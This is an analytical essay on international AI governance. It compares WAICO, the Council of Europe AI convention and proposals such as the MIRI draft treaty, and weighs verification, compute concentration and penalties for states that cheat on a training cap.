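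The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras worries that WAICO could start with very few members and stay small if other signatories are slow to ratify. A threshold this low would be risky if the treaty imposed burdensome duties, because the first members might have to carry them out while the rest waited. But WAICO's first members risk little beyond their annual contributions, so they have less need to be sure that others will join.

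WAICO could be deeper in practice than on paper. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, notes that most members have limited technology of their own and may adopt standards led by China. A country that buys Chinese systems and trains its officials to run them may change its behaviour a great deal without any treaty clause requiring it. That would still be a different kind of depth from limiting dangerous models.

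### Fifteen instruments scored

In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared fifteen international AI instruments in June 2026, a month before countries signed the WAICO agreement. They scored each instrument's institutions from 0 to 5, with one point each for a published charter, a secretariat, its own budget, voting rules and a settled membership list. They also recorded who may join. Four instruments were open to every state: WAICO, a Chinese initiative from 2023, the UNESCO recommendation and the pair of UN bodies. The other eleven were regional or restricted to certain countries.

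The apparent trade-off between breadth and depth in these scores depends heavily on WAICO. The four open instruments average 2.0 on machinery and the other eleven average 2.9, but WAICO scored 1 because it was still only a proposal. The agreement that countries signed in July provides for all five features. Raising WAICO's score to 5 brings the open instruments' average to 3.0 and eliminates the gap.

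| Machinery score | Open to every state | Regional or restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments | 4 | 11 |
| Range, as published | 1 to 3 | 1 to 5 |
| Average, as published | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Average with WAICO at 5 | 3.0 | 2.9 |
| Average with WAICO at 5 and without the EU's AI Act | 3.0 | 2.7 |

The last row leaves out the AI Act, which has the only published score of 5, because it is a European Union law, not an agreement that states negotiated as independent parties. The comparison is weak evidence either way, because one new signing ceremony can reverse it and the variation within each group was larger than the gap between them from the start. Among the restricted instruments, for example, a statement by the BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, scores 1, while the Council of Europe convention scores 4.

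An agreement's institutional machinery is also a poor measure of its depth. The UN panel and Dialogue score 3, though they don't require any government to change its policy. New START let inspectors count warheads on the other side's missiles, yet it would score perhaps 2, because it had a public text and a defined membership but no secretariat, budget or voting rules.

The study measures breadth by the rules of entry rather than the number of parties. WAICO received the maximum score of 1 when it had no members, because any state would be able to join. The Bletchley declaration, which already had 28 countries, received 0.6. Guey and colleagues wanted to find WAICO's place among existing bodies, and the rules of entry may matter more than a count of members for that purpose. They acknowledge that other readers might score the texts differently and that they have not tested how well independent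 coders would agree.

Guey and colleagues find that the Western-led instruments mostly concentrate on safety and rights, while those led by China, BRICS and the African Union put more weight on development and national sovereignty. They also predicted that WAICO would attract mainly developing countries and impose no political test on them, and both predictions have held so far. Georgia is the only state that has signed both the WAICO agreement and the Council of Europe convention. Because the two groups of countries want such different things, we can't attribute the difference in their obligations to the size of the groups.

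### What the Council of Europe gave up

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. Its AI convention is the first treaty on AI with general legal obligations. Hoxtell's study of the negotiations shows that governments weighed breadth against depth quite openly.

A committee began preparatory work in 2019 and recommended a binding treaty rather than another set of voluntary principles. Negotiations started in 2022, but the European Commission slowed them until it had its own mandate, and they became serious only in spring 2023. According to CADE's *Council of Europe adopts first-ever international treaty on AI*, all 46 Council of Europe members, the EU and 11 other states took part. Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding AI* lists the 11 states as Argentina,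 Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay.

Only the 46 members could vote, but Hoxtell found that the United States and the European Commission dominated the talks. The United States had no vote, but it had leverage because it could leave and the Europeans wanted it to join.

The text that the Council of Europe (2024) published requires governments to make sure that their own use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks, give people a way to complain about harmful decisions and report on what they have done within two years of joining. The reports go to a conference of the members, which can make recommendations but has no inspectors. The main exceptions are these:

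- Private companies. The full obligations apply to companies only when they act for a public authority. For everything else, a government must "address risks and impacts", but it can choose between applying the treaty's rules and taking "other appropriate measures".
- National security and defence. Governments need not apply the treaty to activities that protect their national security, although these must still respect international law. National defence is outside the treaty altogether.
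- Research. The treaty does not cover AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

The research exception matters most for frontier AI, because a developer could train and study a very powerful model for months before the convention applied to it. Even without that exception, the convention would not have limited the size of a training run, because its negotiators were mainly concerned with how people use AI.

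Negotiators seem to have conceded the option on private companies to get wider membership. Hoxtell's interviews indicate that European negotiators accepted a more flexible text in return for a more global treaty. Germany, France and Spain were among the EU members that put broad participation ahead of an ambitious text. The United States wanted to regulate only public uses of AI, and Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom supported its demand for flexibility. Congress had not decided how to regulate AI companies, so American negotiators didn't want to make promises that the government might be unable to keep.

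Javadi's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* adds that, without this option, the United States might have left the talks. The two accounts agree, but Javadi cites no participants for this point, and European officials who spoke to Hoxtell had a reason to describe a weak text as a concession to others. Still, both sides' demands were known at the time, and the final wording is what we would expect from a compromise between them.

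The evidence is much weaker for national security and defence. Hoxtell counts the national security exemption among the treaty's main compromises, but European governments probably wanted it too, since they exempted military and national security uses from their own AI Act. The Council of Europe's 1949 statute also excludes national defence from the Council's work. A treaty among European states alone would very likely have had similar exceptions.

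Where the Europeans did make concessions, they did so to bring in one powerful state and its allies more than to gain a large number of members. They also gave up little. EU countries already had to follow the AI Act, which covers private companies, and EU officials knew that complying with the Act would satisfy the convention. By Downs and colleagues' definition, the convention therefore has almost no depth for the EU, however strict its text looks. A stricter text would mainly have changed what other countries had to do.

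The option also works as a mild form of differentiated obligations. Each government declares how it will deal with private companies, and the Dutch government's Treaty Database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that the declarations differ. Norway will apply the treaty's rules to companies, the EU will do so through the AI Act, and Ukraine has chosen other measures. As in Gilligan's model, an ambitious member doesn't have to lower its own standards to keep a reluctant member in the treaty, but as with the Paris pledges, nobody has to do more in return.

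So far the Europeans have received little for their concession. By late October 2026, only five of the 11 non-European states that took part in the negotiations had signed: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. No state that stayed out of the negotiations had signed. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but no individual state had done so. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, before it binds anyone. The US signature had some value as a political signal, but the Senate would still have to approve the treaty.

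Civil society groups such as Access Now had warned that the treaty might become a statement of principles with little legal force. They wanted a stricter text, but we can't know how many states would have signed it. The EU and a few neighbours such as Norway might have agreed to bind companies fully, but those countries have few frontier developers, and the AI Act already imposed many such obligations inside the EU.

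### Why small groups did not go deeper

The G7 and the network of safety institutes did not agree on binding duties, even though they had few members and most were allies. This suggests that a large membership is not the main obstacle. Several factors could explain this result, and they probably reinforce one another.

The reluctance of the United States is one reason small groups have not agreed on stronger AI rules. It belongs to the G7, helped to found the network and shaped the Council of Europe convention. When the most important member of a small group is also the most reluctant, keeping the group small does not strengthen the rule. Because the United States had a part in all three, the Western agreements are not independent tests of whether small groups make stronger rules. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* observes that only a few states take part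 continuously in the most significant initiatives, so the same governments bring the same objections from one meeting to the next.

But American reluctance can't be the only reason for voluntary agreements on AI. The United States belongs to neither BRICS nor the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and their texts on AI are voluntary too. Many of their members are more interested in gaining access to AI than in limiting it. Few members have companies that could train a frontier model, so a strict rule would bring them little direct benefit unless it also bound the United States and China.

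Competition with outsiders also matters. If the G7 accepted a cap on training, China could continue without one, and members might fear falling behind more than they feared the AI models they had agreed not to build. The small Western groups offered outsiders no reward for accepting such a cap and threatened no penalty for refusing. Under those conditions, models of free riding also predict weak commitments.

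Governments may also prefer voluntary terms because AI changes quickly. They can revise a code of conduct at the next summit, whereas the Council of Europe took five years to get from its first committee to a treaty, which is still not in force. The speed of change is a sensible reason to avoid fixing technical details in law, but a less convincing reason to have no duties at all, since a treaty can set a firm obligation and let a separate body update the details.

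A limited group of countries can do more, as the EU has done. Its AI Act binds companies in 27 countries, and the European Commission can fine those that break it. But EU members already had common courts, an executive that enforces the law and a procedure for outvoting reluctant governments. They built these over decades, mainly to run a common market. Limiting membership would not be enough for another group of states to copy the AI Act.

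Existing agreements show what governments have wanted so far, but not whether a small group would refuse intrusive obligations if someone proposed them seriously. The G7 set out to write a voluntary code, not to negotiate over inspections, and the safety institutes set out to improve their tests.

In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. It includes the United States and China, the members that a frontier AI agreement most needs, but it normally works by consensus.

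Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The EU put its own law first and made sure that the Council of Europe convention would add nothing to its obligations. Britain's approach leaves more room for an agreement that changes what its members do, although governments without their own laws may again resist firm commitments. Much will depend on what governments mean by "independent checks", since the phrase could cover both an auditor hired and paid by a company and a foreign inspector in a data centre.

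## Which intrusive AI obligations a small group could keep

A small group of states could report AI incidents to one another and share safety tests regardless of what other states did. Inspections and a cap on training depend much more on who is in the group, because members would accept them mainly to restrain particular rivals. The table answers four questions about each of the five obligations, assuming present technology.

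| Obligation | Must the rule be the same for all? | Do members gain if outsiders do nothing? | Does checking expose secrets? | Who must be inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | No | Yes | Few, though reports can reveal unfixed flaws | Any states that trust one another |
| Sharing of safety tests | No | Yes | Some, since results show what unreleased models can do | The United States or China, preferably both |
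| Register of computing sites | Only the size that triggers it | Somewhat | Few about location, more about military use and smuggled chips | Chip producers and the main host countries |
| On-site inspection | No, but rivals will argue over what counts as equal | Only if members distrust one another | Many | The rivals themselves |
| Cap on training | Yes, near the danger level | Until outsiders catch up | Many, because it needs inspections | The United States, China and the chip producers |

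### Reports and test results

Members can share incident reports only with each other, so outsiders can't free ride on them. A government that learns from one member's report how an AI system failed can protect its own hospitals or power grid, even if no other country reports anything. The reporting duty is also lighter for countries with few AI systems, since they have less to report.

A small membership also helps because an early report may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed yet, and governments would hesitate to send that description to 190 others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a research group's running list of findings, includes an October 2026 test of GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download. The model turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. But no one can easily tell when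 a state has kept an incident quiet, so the reporting obligation may have little depth in practice.

Test results are more sensitive and also hard to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) notes that models a company keeps secret and uses only internally are harder to monitor than released ones. A government that receives a test result therefore has to trust that the company tested its best model.

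The group also needs members that have results from frontier models to share. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading frontier developers in the United States and dozens of strong developers in China. A group that included neither country could compare testing methods, as the safety institutes do, but would have few such results of its own.

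### Where the chips are

The location of the chips matters a great deal for the other three obligations. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026 that 72 percent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. An earlier Epoch AI count covering large chip clusters gave similar shares. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share will rise to about 15 percent by 2031, with 5 percent for Europe and 11 percent for the rest of the world.

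| Measure | Date | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute supplied since 2022, by location | October 2026 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
| Performance of large AI clusters, by location | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | About 10% |
| AI compute by owner, as a forecast assumes | 2031 | About 69% | 15% | About 16% |

A treaty between the United States and China alone would cover about four-fifths of the world's AI compute, while a treaty among all the other countries would cover less than a fifth. Frontier model training is even more concentrated. A chart that the author Dror Poleg drew from Epoch AI's data in August 2026 shows the two countries with nearly all of the estimated compute used for that training.

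Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71 percent of this compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The American government could make them register their foreign data centres even if the host countries stayed out of the agreement, though inspectors would still need those countries' permission to enter. A register limited to frontier model developers would not be enough. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably goes to others, and a developer could rent some of that compute for a large training run.

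Even fewer countries make the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a supply chain that depends on a handful of firms. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors. Only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the fast memory that AI chips need. The governments of Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and the United States could track nearly every new chip from the factory to the data centre. Taiwan is an awkward partner for a treaty, however, because most governments don't recognise it as a state and China claims it.

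Tracking new chips does not locate the ones already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller or unknown owners elsewhere.

Some of China's chips arrived in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit of compute. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total. An honest Chinese declaration would show the United States where its controls had failed and might expose the companies that bought the chips. China would probably want an amnesty first, and Washington might find that hard to grant.

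### Why concentration does not bring agreement

Because few countries hold the AI chips, fewer governments have to agree, but each has more power to block a deal, as Russia had with the Kyoto Protocol. The United States is in the strongest position and may think it has the least to gain from an agreement.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines when a country leading the race to advanced AI would still join an agreement. In a simple version of its argument, the leader values an equal agreement at 1, winning the race at 1.5 and losing at 0. If the leader has an 80 percent chance of winning and there is no risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 1.2, so it prefers to race. It prefers the agreement only if it believes that racing has more than a one in six chance of causing a catastrophe that wipes out the value of winning. If it puts that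 chance at 5 percent, racing is worth 1.14, and the weaker country would have to offer concessions worth at least 0.14 to persuade it to join. The paper finds that joining can be the better choice even for a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning, given plausible values for winning and for the risk of catastrophe.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) is more optimistic. It argues that a race to AI far beyond human abilities would defeat its own purpose, so states race only because they don't trust each other to hold back. On this view, rational governments would need little enforcement once each was confident the other had stopped. The argument is reasonable if both governments believe in the danger. If one thinks it could win safely, trust is no longer the main problem.

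### What inspectors would learn

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' job into finding out whether anyone is hiding a data centre and checking whether the declared ones are doing what their owners say.

Finding large sites requires little intrusion. Koopmanschap and Barten write that satellites reliably detect data centres that use more than 10 megawatts of power, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of computing equipment, far above that limit. Its compute is only 7 percent of the largest American site's.

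But if developers learn to train dangerous models with fewer chips, the sites they use could become too small for satellites to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the tracking of new chips does. Inspectors might then have to search ordinary warehouses and offices, so the same cap would become more intrusive over time.

Checking a chip's location can be less intrusive. A trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this method as not invasive and suggests that export controls could serve as a trial for wider agreements. A chip register could rely on this method, though it doesn't show what the chip computes.

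A cap requires that information, which is close to what companies most want to hide: their code, their data and their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check compliance.

- Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use.
- Three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies.

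The methods that rely on people need little preparation, but they depend on someone knowing about a violation and being willing to report it. A determined state could probably evade the technical methods until research advances much further. Ordinary inspections are possible today, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, but they take many people and can't be continuous. An inspector in a server hall also can't tell by looking what the servers are running.

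For now, inspecting from a distance would reveal too little to verify compliance, and inspecting closely enough to verify it might expose secrets. Researchers are working on ways to avoid this problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that records a data centre's traffic for later checking, without either side having to trust the other's processors. If it worked, inspectors would mainly need to check that nobody had tampered with it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that they could do this by opening only a few randomly chosen racks. Scher and Thiergart advise states not to put AI data centres next to sensitive military sites, which would keep inspectors away from some secrets.

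Rivals would also argue about what equal inspection means. If inspectors visited in proportion to compute, American sites would get about seven visits for every one in China. If each country received the same number of visits, inspectors would examine China's compute about seven times as thoroughly. New START avoided most of this problem because the American and Russian arsenals were similar in size.

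Allies could settle such questions more easily, but they would gain less from inspecting one another. The United States has little need to inspect British data centres to find out whether Britain is secretly ahead. If allies opened their data centres while China did not, their companies would bear the burden of inspection without any assurance about the competitor that worries them most. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* raises the same concern about democratic allies following safeguards that others ignore. A group small enough to trust its members may therefore have little use for inspection, except as practice for a later agreement with a rival.

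### A cap while an outsider builds

A cap on training runs can protect members for a while even if an outsider ignores it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a case where the NATO countries and China have an agreement, and a state outside it gets enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around 4 months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt-scale site should take 12.

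Suppose the outsider already has the chips and the knowledge, and a training run takes three months. Members notice the construction after two months. They give four months' notice that they are leaving the cap, as Finke recommends, and then train a larger model in data centres they already have. They finish nine months after the outsider started building.

| Case | Outsider finishes | Members finish | Members' lead |
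|---|---|---|---|
| 12-month build | Month 15 | Month 9 | 6 months |
| 12-month build, noticed after 8 months | Month 15 | Month 15 | None |
| 6-month build, because a smaller site is enough | Month 9 | Month 9 | None |
| 4-month build | Month 7 | Month 9 | 2 months behind |
| 12-month build, then a year's wait for chips | Month 27 | Month 9 | 18 months |

Finke chose a four-month notice period to match the fastest build, so that members could stay ahead. In this example, though, members facing a four-month build would at best draw level with the outsider, even if they noticed the build on its first day. Four months is already short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements. A shorter period would help members respond to an outsider, but would also make it easier for any of them to leave for other reasons.

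Staying ahead also does not protect members from a model that is dangerous whoever builds it. Based on the last row of the table, a better response may be to delay the outsider by denying it chips, which most countries could not replace. Epoch AI estimates that even Huawei, China's main chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei's shortage of fast memory should ease by 2028, but Epoch AI expects the performance of each chip to limit its compute production after that. Huawei's first AI chip designed to solve this problem is due in 2030.

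Export decisions could undo much of that delay. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million of Nvidia's H200 chips would give China more compute than it could produce at home until at least 2028 or 2029.

### How long a lead lasts

China is a different kind of outsider because it already has large data centres and strong developers. Finke puts its best models around seven months behind American ones, and Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months. If a Western group adopted a cap without China, the group's safe period would depend mostly on how fast China could close that gap.

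The answer may be longer than 7 months, for a reason that Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, explains. A follower advances partly through its own research and partly by copying the leader. When the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it slows down as it gets closer. If its own research proceeds at a steady pace, it catches up after

T = ln(1 + u) / δ months,

where δ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and u is how much progress comes from copying, compared with the follower's own research, at the moment the leader stops.

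Suppose the leader is six steps ahead and each country has been moving one step a month. If the follower gets four-fifths of its progress from copying, u is 4 and δ is 0.8 divided by 6, or 0.133.

| Share of the follower's progress that comes from copying | Time to catch up |
|---|---|
| None | 6 months |
| Half | 8.3 months |
| Four-fifths | 12.1 months |

Gan's full model, in which research speeds up as AI improves, also gives 12 months for a follower that starts six months behind. That figure is an illustration rather than a forecast, because the model relies on assumed numbers and nobody has measured how much of China's progress comes from copying.

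The model is more useful for showing what would change the result. If both countries stop training but their data centres keep growing, the gap between their AI models stays the same, but the follower could close it faster after restarting. Its catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after a one-year pause and 5.7 months after a two-year pause, assuming compute doubles every six months. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of newly sold chips is doubling every nine months, so the catch-up time would probably shrink more slowly. An agreement could slow this decline further by limiting new data centres as well as training runs.

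Members could also lengthen the safe period by giving outsiders less to copy, for example through better security against theft and restrictions on releasing model weights. In Gan's model, halving the rate of copying raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5.

Openly released models already follow the frontier closely. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that they lagged the best closed models by four months on average, and in October that the lag in hacking ability was 6 to 7 months. *How far behind are open models?* gives a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 on private ones. The private figure may be the better guide, because developers can't train their models on questions they haven't seen. Still, if members kept releasing models up to the cap, an outsider could start from there for free, and nobody can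 recall a model that people have downloaded. Epoch AI also found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's computer matched the frontier within a year, and no data centre inspection would catch someone using one of those.

Chips are the most obvious reward founders could offer for joining, but members that receive them are better placed to leave and race. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months without copying anything. Founders could instead offer access to computers on their own territory, and cut off that access if the member left.

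### Penalties that honest members can accept

States that join a cap also have to be deterred from cheating. A heavy penalty could help, but an honest state would have to consider the chance of being punished by mistake, since inspectors might conclude that a data centre serving millions of users is training a forbidden model.

Let B be what an honest member gains over staying outside, before any penalty, and A the extra gain from cheating. The penalty is F. Members punish a cheat with probability p and an honest state, by mistake, with probability q. Cheating increases the expected penalty by (p − q)F, which has to exceed A. Honest membership costs qF on average, which has to stay below B. The penalty must therefore satisfy

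A / (p − q) < F < B / q.

Suppose honest membership is worth 6 and cheating would bring another 9.

| Quality of inspections | Cheats punished | Honest members punished | Penalty must be above | Penalty must be below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 5% | 20 | 120 |
| Poor | 30% | 15% | 60 | 40 |

Any penalty between 20 and 120 works if inspections are good, but none works if they are poor, because a penalty large enough to deter cheats also keeps honest states from joining. A workable penalty exists only if p/q is greater than 1 + A/B, so in this example members must be more than two and a half times as likely to punish a cheat as an honest state. This ratio has to be higher when cheating is more valuable. A state gains little by failing to file an incident report, so rough checks would be enough there. It could gain a great deal by secretly training a model with military uses, so a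 rule against that could require much more accurate inspections.

The formula is also too generous because it assumes members can collect the penalty. A state can leave the agreement, as Canada left the Kyoto Protocol, and no group could easily fine the United States or China. The penalty each would fear most is the other resuming its own training.

Gan's model uses this threat. In its main example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other finds out too late. A 32 percent chance of timely discovery is enough to make cheating no better than complying. But at that rate cheating would still succeed 68 percent of the time, and a government that regarded a secret breakthrough as a mortal danger would want a much higher chance of discovery.

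As the catch-up time falls, inspectors have to find cheating sooner, which costs more. In the example, compliance is worth 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will spend more than that on monitoring. The necessary monitoring costs each country 0.86 at the start, 1.20 after a year and 1.80 after two, so the agreement can hold only until month 18.9. If both countries also did the same safety research and could verify it, cooperation would be worth more and could last until month 25.5. If monitoring cost twice as much, the two countries would never agree.

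Gan counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes, not the secrets it exposes. If losing secrets harmed each country as much as the monitoring itself, the total burden would double and there would be no agreement. Halving the burden from Gan's original figure would allow the pause to last for more than 31 months. Inspections that take less money and effort and reveal less could therefore help a cap between the United States and China more than the signatures of a hundred states without large data centres.

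## How proposals for AI agreements choose their members

Nearly everyone who has proposed an AI agreement wants both strict rules and wide membership in the end. The proposals differ over who should join first and what would make the others join later. Some would start with the United States and China, some with a group of allies, and some with almost every state.

### A council of two

The fullest proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They fear that AI far beyond human abilities could cause human extinction no matter who builds it, so they want every country to stop working towards it, possibly for decades.

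The draft requires inspections, a chip register and a cap on the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Members would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than developers were using for models near the frontier in mid-2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored site. A hidden cluster of that size would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations.

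The draft also restricts research. It cites an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given result to a third each year. At that rate, after four years a permitted training run could achieve what would once have taken 81 times as much computing. Members would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

Any state could join, but at first only the United States and China would sit on the executive council. Both would have to agree on every new decision, and either could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the monitoring. Other members could suggest amendments, but the council could ignore them. Once the two agreed on an amendment, it would take effect for all members.

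Under this design, a new member takes on the duties without getting a veto, so it cannot keep the rule weak as a reluctant state can under consensus. If states' preferences were spread at random, as in the earlier pollution example, the more reluctant of two veto holders would prefer a limit of about 67 on average, and such a pair could agree to a limit as low as 33. With 190 vetoes, the lowest possible limit was about 99.

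The United States and China would have a great deal of power over the other members. Before a French company, for example, could start a training run in the middle range, an American and a Chinese inspector would both have to approve it in writing at the site. Scher and colleagues liken their council to the governing board of the IAEA, but that board has 35 members and can vote. They expect that other powerful states may get seats on the council too. Each seat would add a veto, so if the founders used seats to attract members, they would again face the trade-off between breadth and depth.

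Other states would have two main reasons to join. Normally, only members could buy AI chips. And any state that tried to build a banned system, member or not, would face sanctions first and, as a last resort, sabotage or air strikes on its data centres.

The draft also includes terms meant to stop states from joining for the chips and then leaving. Even members would need the consent of both council members to buy chip-making machines. Before leaving, a state would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters. These terms would make leaving harder than it was for Canada to leave the Kyoto Protocol, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the terms go beyond what they could readily find in past treaties.

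One proposal for Taiwan, which could not easily sign an AI agreement, is to copy its nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the IAEA inspects its nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States.

### Builders outside the agreement

Critics of the draft object that countries outside it would keep building AI. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, replying on the forum LessWrong, concedes that one reckless project could undo the whole effort and that researchers might move to countries without restrictions. Small states might also stay out because monitoring others is expensive.

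Under one proposal, a founding coalition of the United States, China and their close allies would control almost every step of chip production. Non-members would be unable to replace their chips as they wore out. The founders would do most of the early monitoring, making it cheaper for small states to join, and members could refuse to import AI services from non-members.

The proposal aims for at least as many member states as the Non-Proliferation Treaty has. That is a high standard, but it may be too low for the proposal's purpose, because four more states have built nuclear weapons despite that treaty, and by the proposal's reasoning the AI agreement could not survive even one such failure.

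### When the two disagree

A council of the United States and China would have few vetoes, but its two members are rivals. In the five-state pollution example, the two states that preferred limits of 20 and 90 could not have agreed on a limit stricter than 80, while the four states most in favor of strict limits could have agreed on 20. A dozen allies might therefore agree on tighter AI rules than the United States and China could. The argument for starting with the two rivals is that the allies' rules would not bind China.

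Once a strict treaty existed, deadlock would do less harm, because neither country could loosen the limits alone. But the two countries might need to tighten the limits as AI improved. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could tighten them immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both countries approved it.

Deadlock would be most damaging when the United States or China suspected the other of hiding a data centre. Any member could ask for a challenge inspection, but the two countries are the only council members and both would have to approve it, so each could block an inspection on its own territory. The AI draft's inspections are therefore weakest against hidden sites in the two countries with the most chips. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it. The AI draft relies instead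 on permanent monitoring of declared sites and on each country's spies and satellites.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this problem by giving up the two vetoes. It has the same training limits but a council of 15. The five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council would have seats, and a conference with one vote for each party would elect the other ten. A majority of the council (eight states if all 15 voted) could change the limits or order a challenge inspection, even at an American or Chinese site against that country's wishes.

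The larger council could act more easily, but the two countries would be harder to persuade to join. Both have accepted a council that can outvote them on chemical weapons, but they probably value frontier AI far more than chemical weapons.

Scher and colleagues also sketch a gradual route to their treaty, which they call one possible path rather than a recommendation. The two countries would begin with a joint declaration, then open secure lines between officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems and warn each other of large training runs. Other states could adopt the same reporting forms, and binding limits would come later. This route is sequential in a sense, but it starts with the most important states rather than the most willing ones.

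The draft may already need stronger terms. It assumes that models existing in August 2025 could not do much to advance superintelligence research themselves. If today's models can, members would also have to control how companies run them, which the draft predicts would require more invasive checks.

### Trade as the incentive

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) relies on trade to widen membership. It proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries whose laws and regulators met a common minimum standard. Members could ban imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries and stop exporting specialised chips to those countries.

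A country might have to enforce these bans to keep its own certificate. This addresses Barrett's problem that states would rather forgive a cheat than harm themselves by punishing it, because a state that forgave the cheat would risk losing its own access to the other members' markets. The threat is less believable against a very large economy such as the United States, since the other members would lose a lot by decertifying it.

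*Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a shorter article by Trager, Kreps and Harack, suggests that the organisation could begin with "just a few major players". The size of the founders' markets would affect whether other countries join. Suppose certification costs a country 3, and being shut out of an ordinary member's market costs it 1. Two ordinary founders could not persuade the country to join, but four could, and so could a single founder with a market four times as large.

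The full report recommends pursuing a small agreement while talks on a broad one continue. If a few states are ready to go ahead alone, the others can no longer block all rules by stalling. The United States and the European Community had a similar advantage when they left the old GATT for the new World Trade Organization.

Companies would deal with national regulators rather than foreign inspectors. This would protect trade secrets and should make it easier for states with leading developers to join, but other governments would learn less about what those developers were doing. Customs officials would also have to decide which goods count as made with AI, which could come to include almost everything as more firms use it.

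The proposal's most serious gap is that it leaves out AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues reply that military agreements will take longer, that they expect the serious risks to appear first in private companies, and that civilian rules could serve as a trial for military ones. This is a good argument for starting with safety standards, but it works less well for a cap on training, because one exempt military project could build the model that the cap was meant to prevent.

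### General terms first, details later

In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas consider a framework convention that almost every state would join at the start. The convention would set out broad aims, and members would add detailed protocols later. In principle, wide membership need not make the protocols shallow, since states that dislike a protocol can decline to ratify it. The ozone agreements developed this way, with only two years between the Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol.

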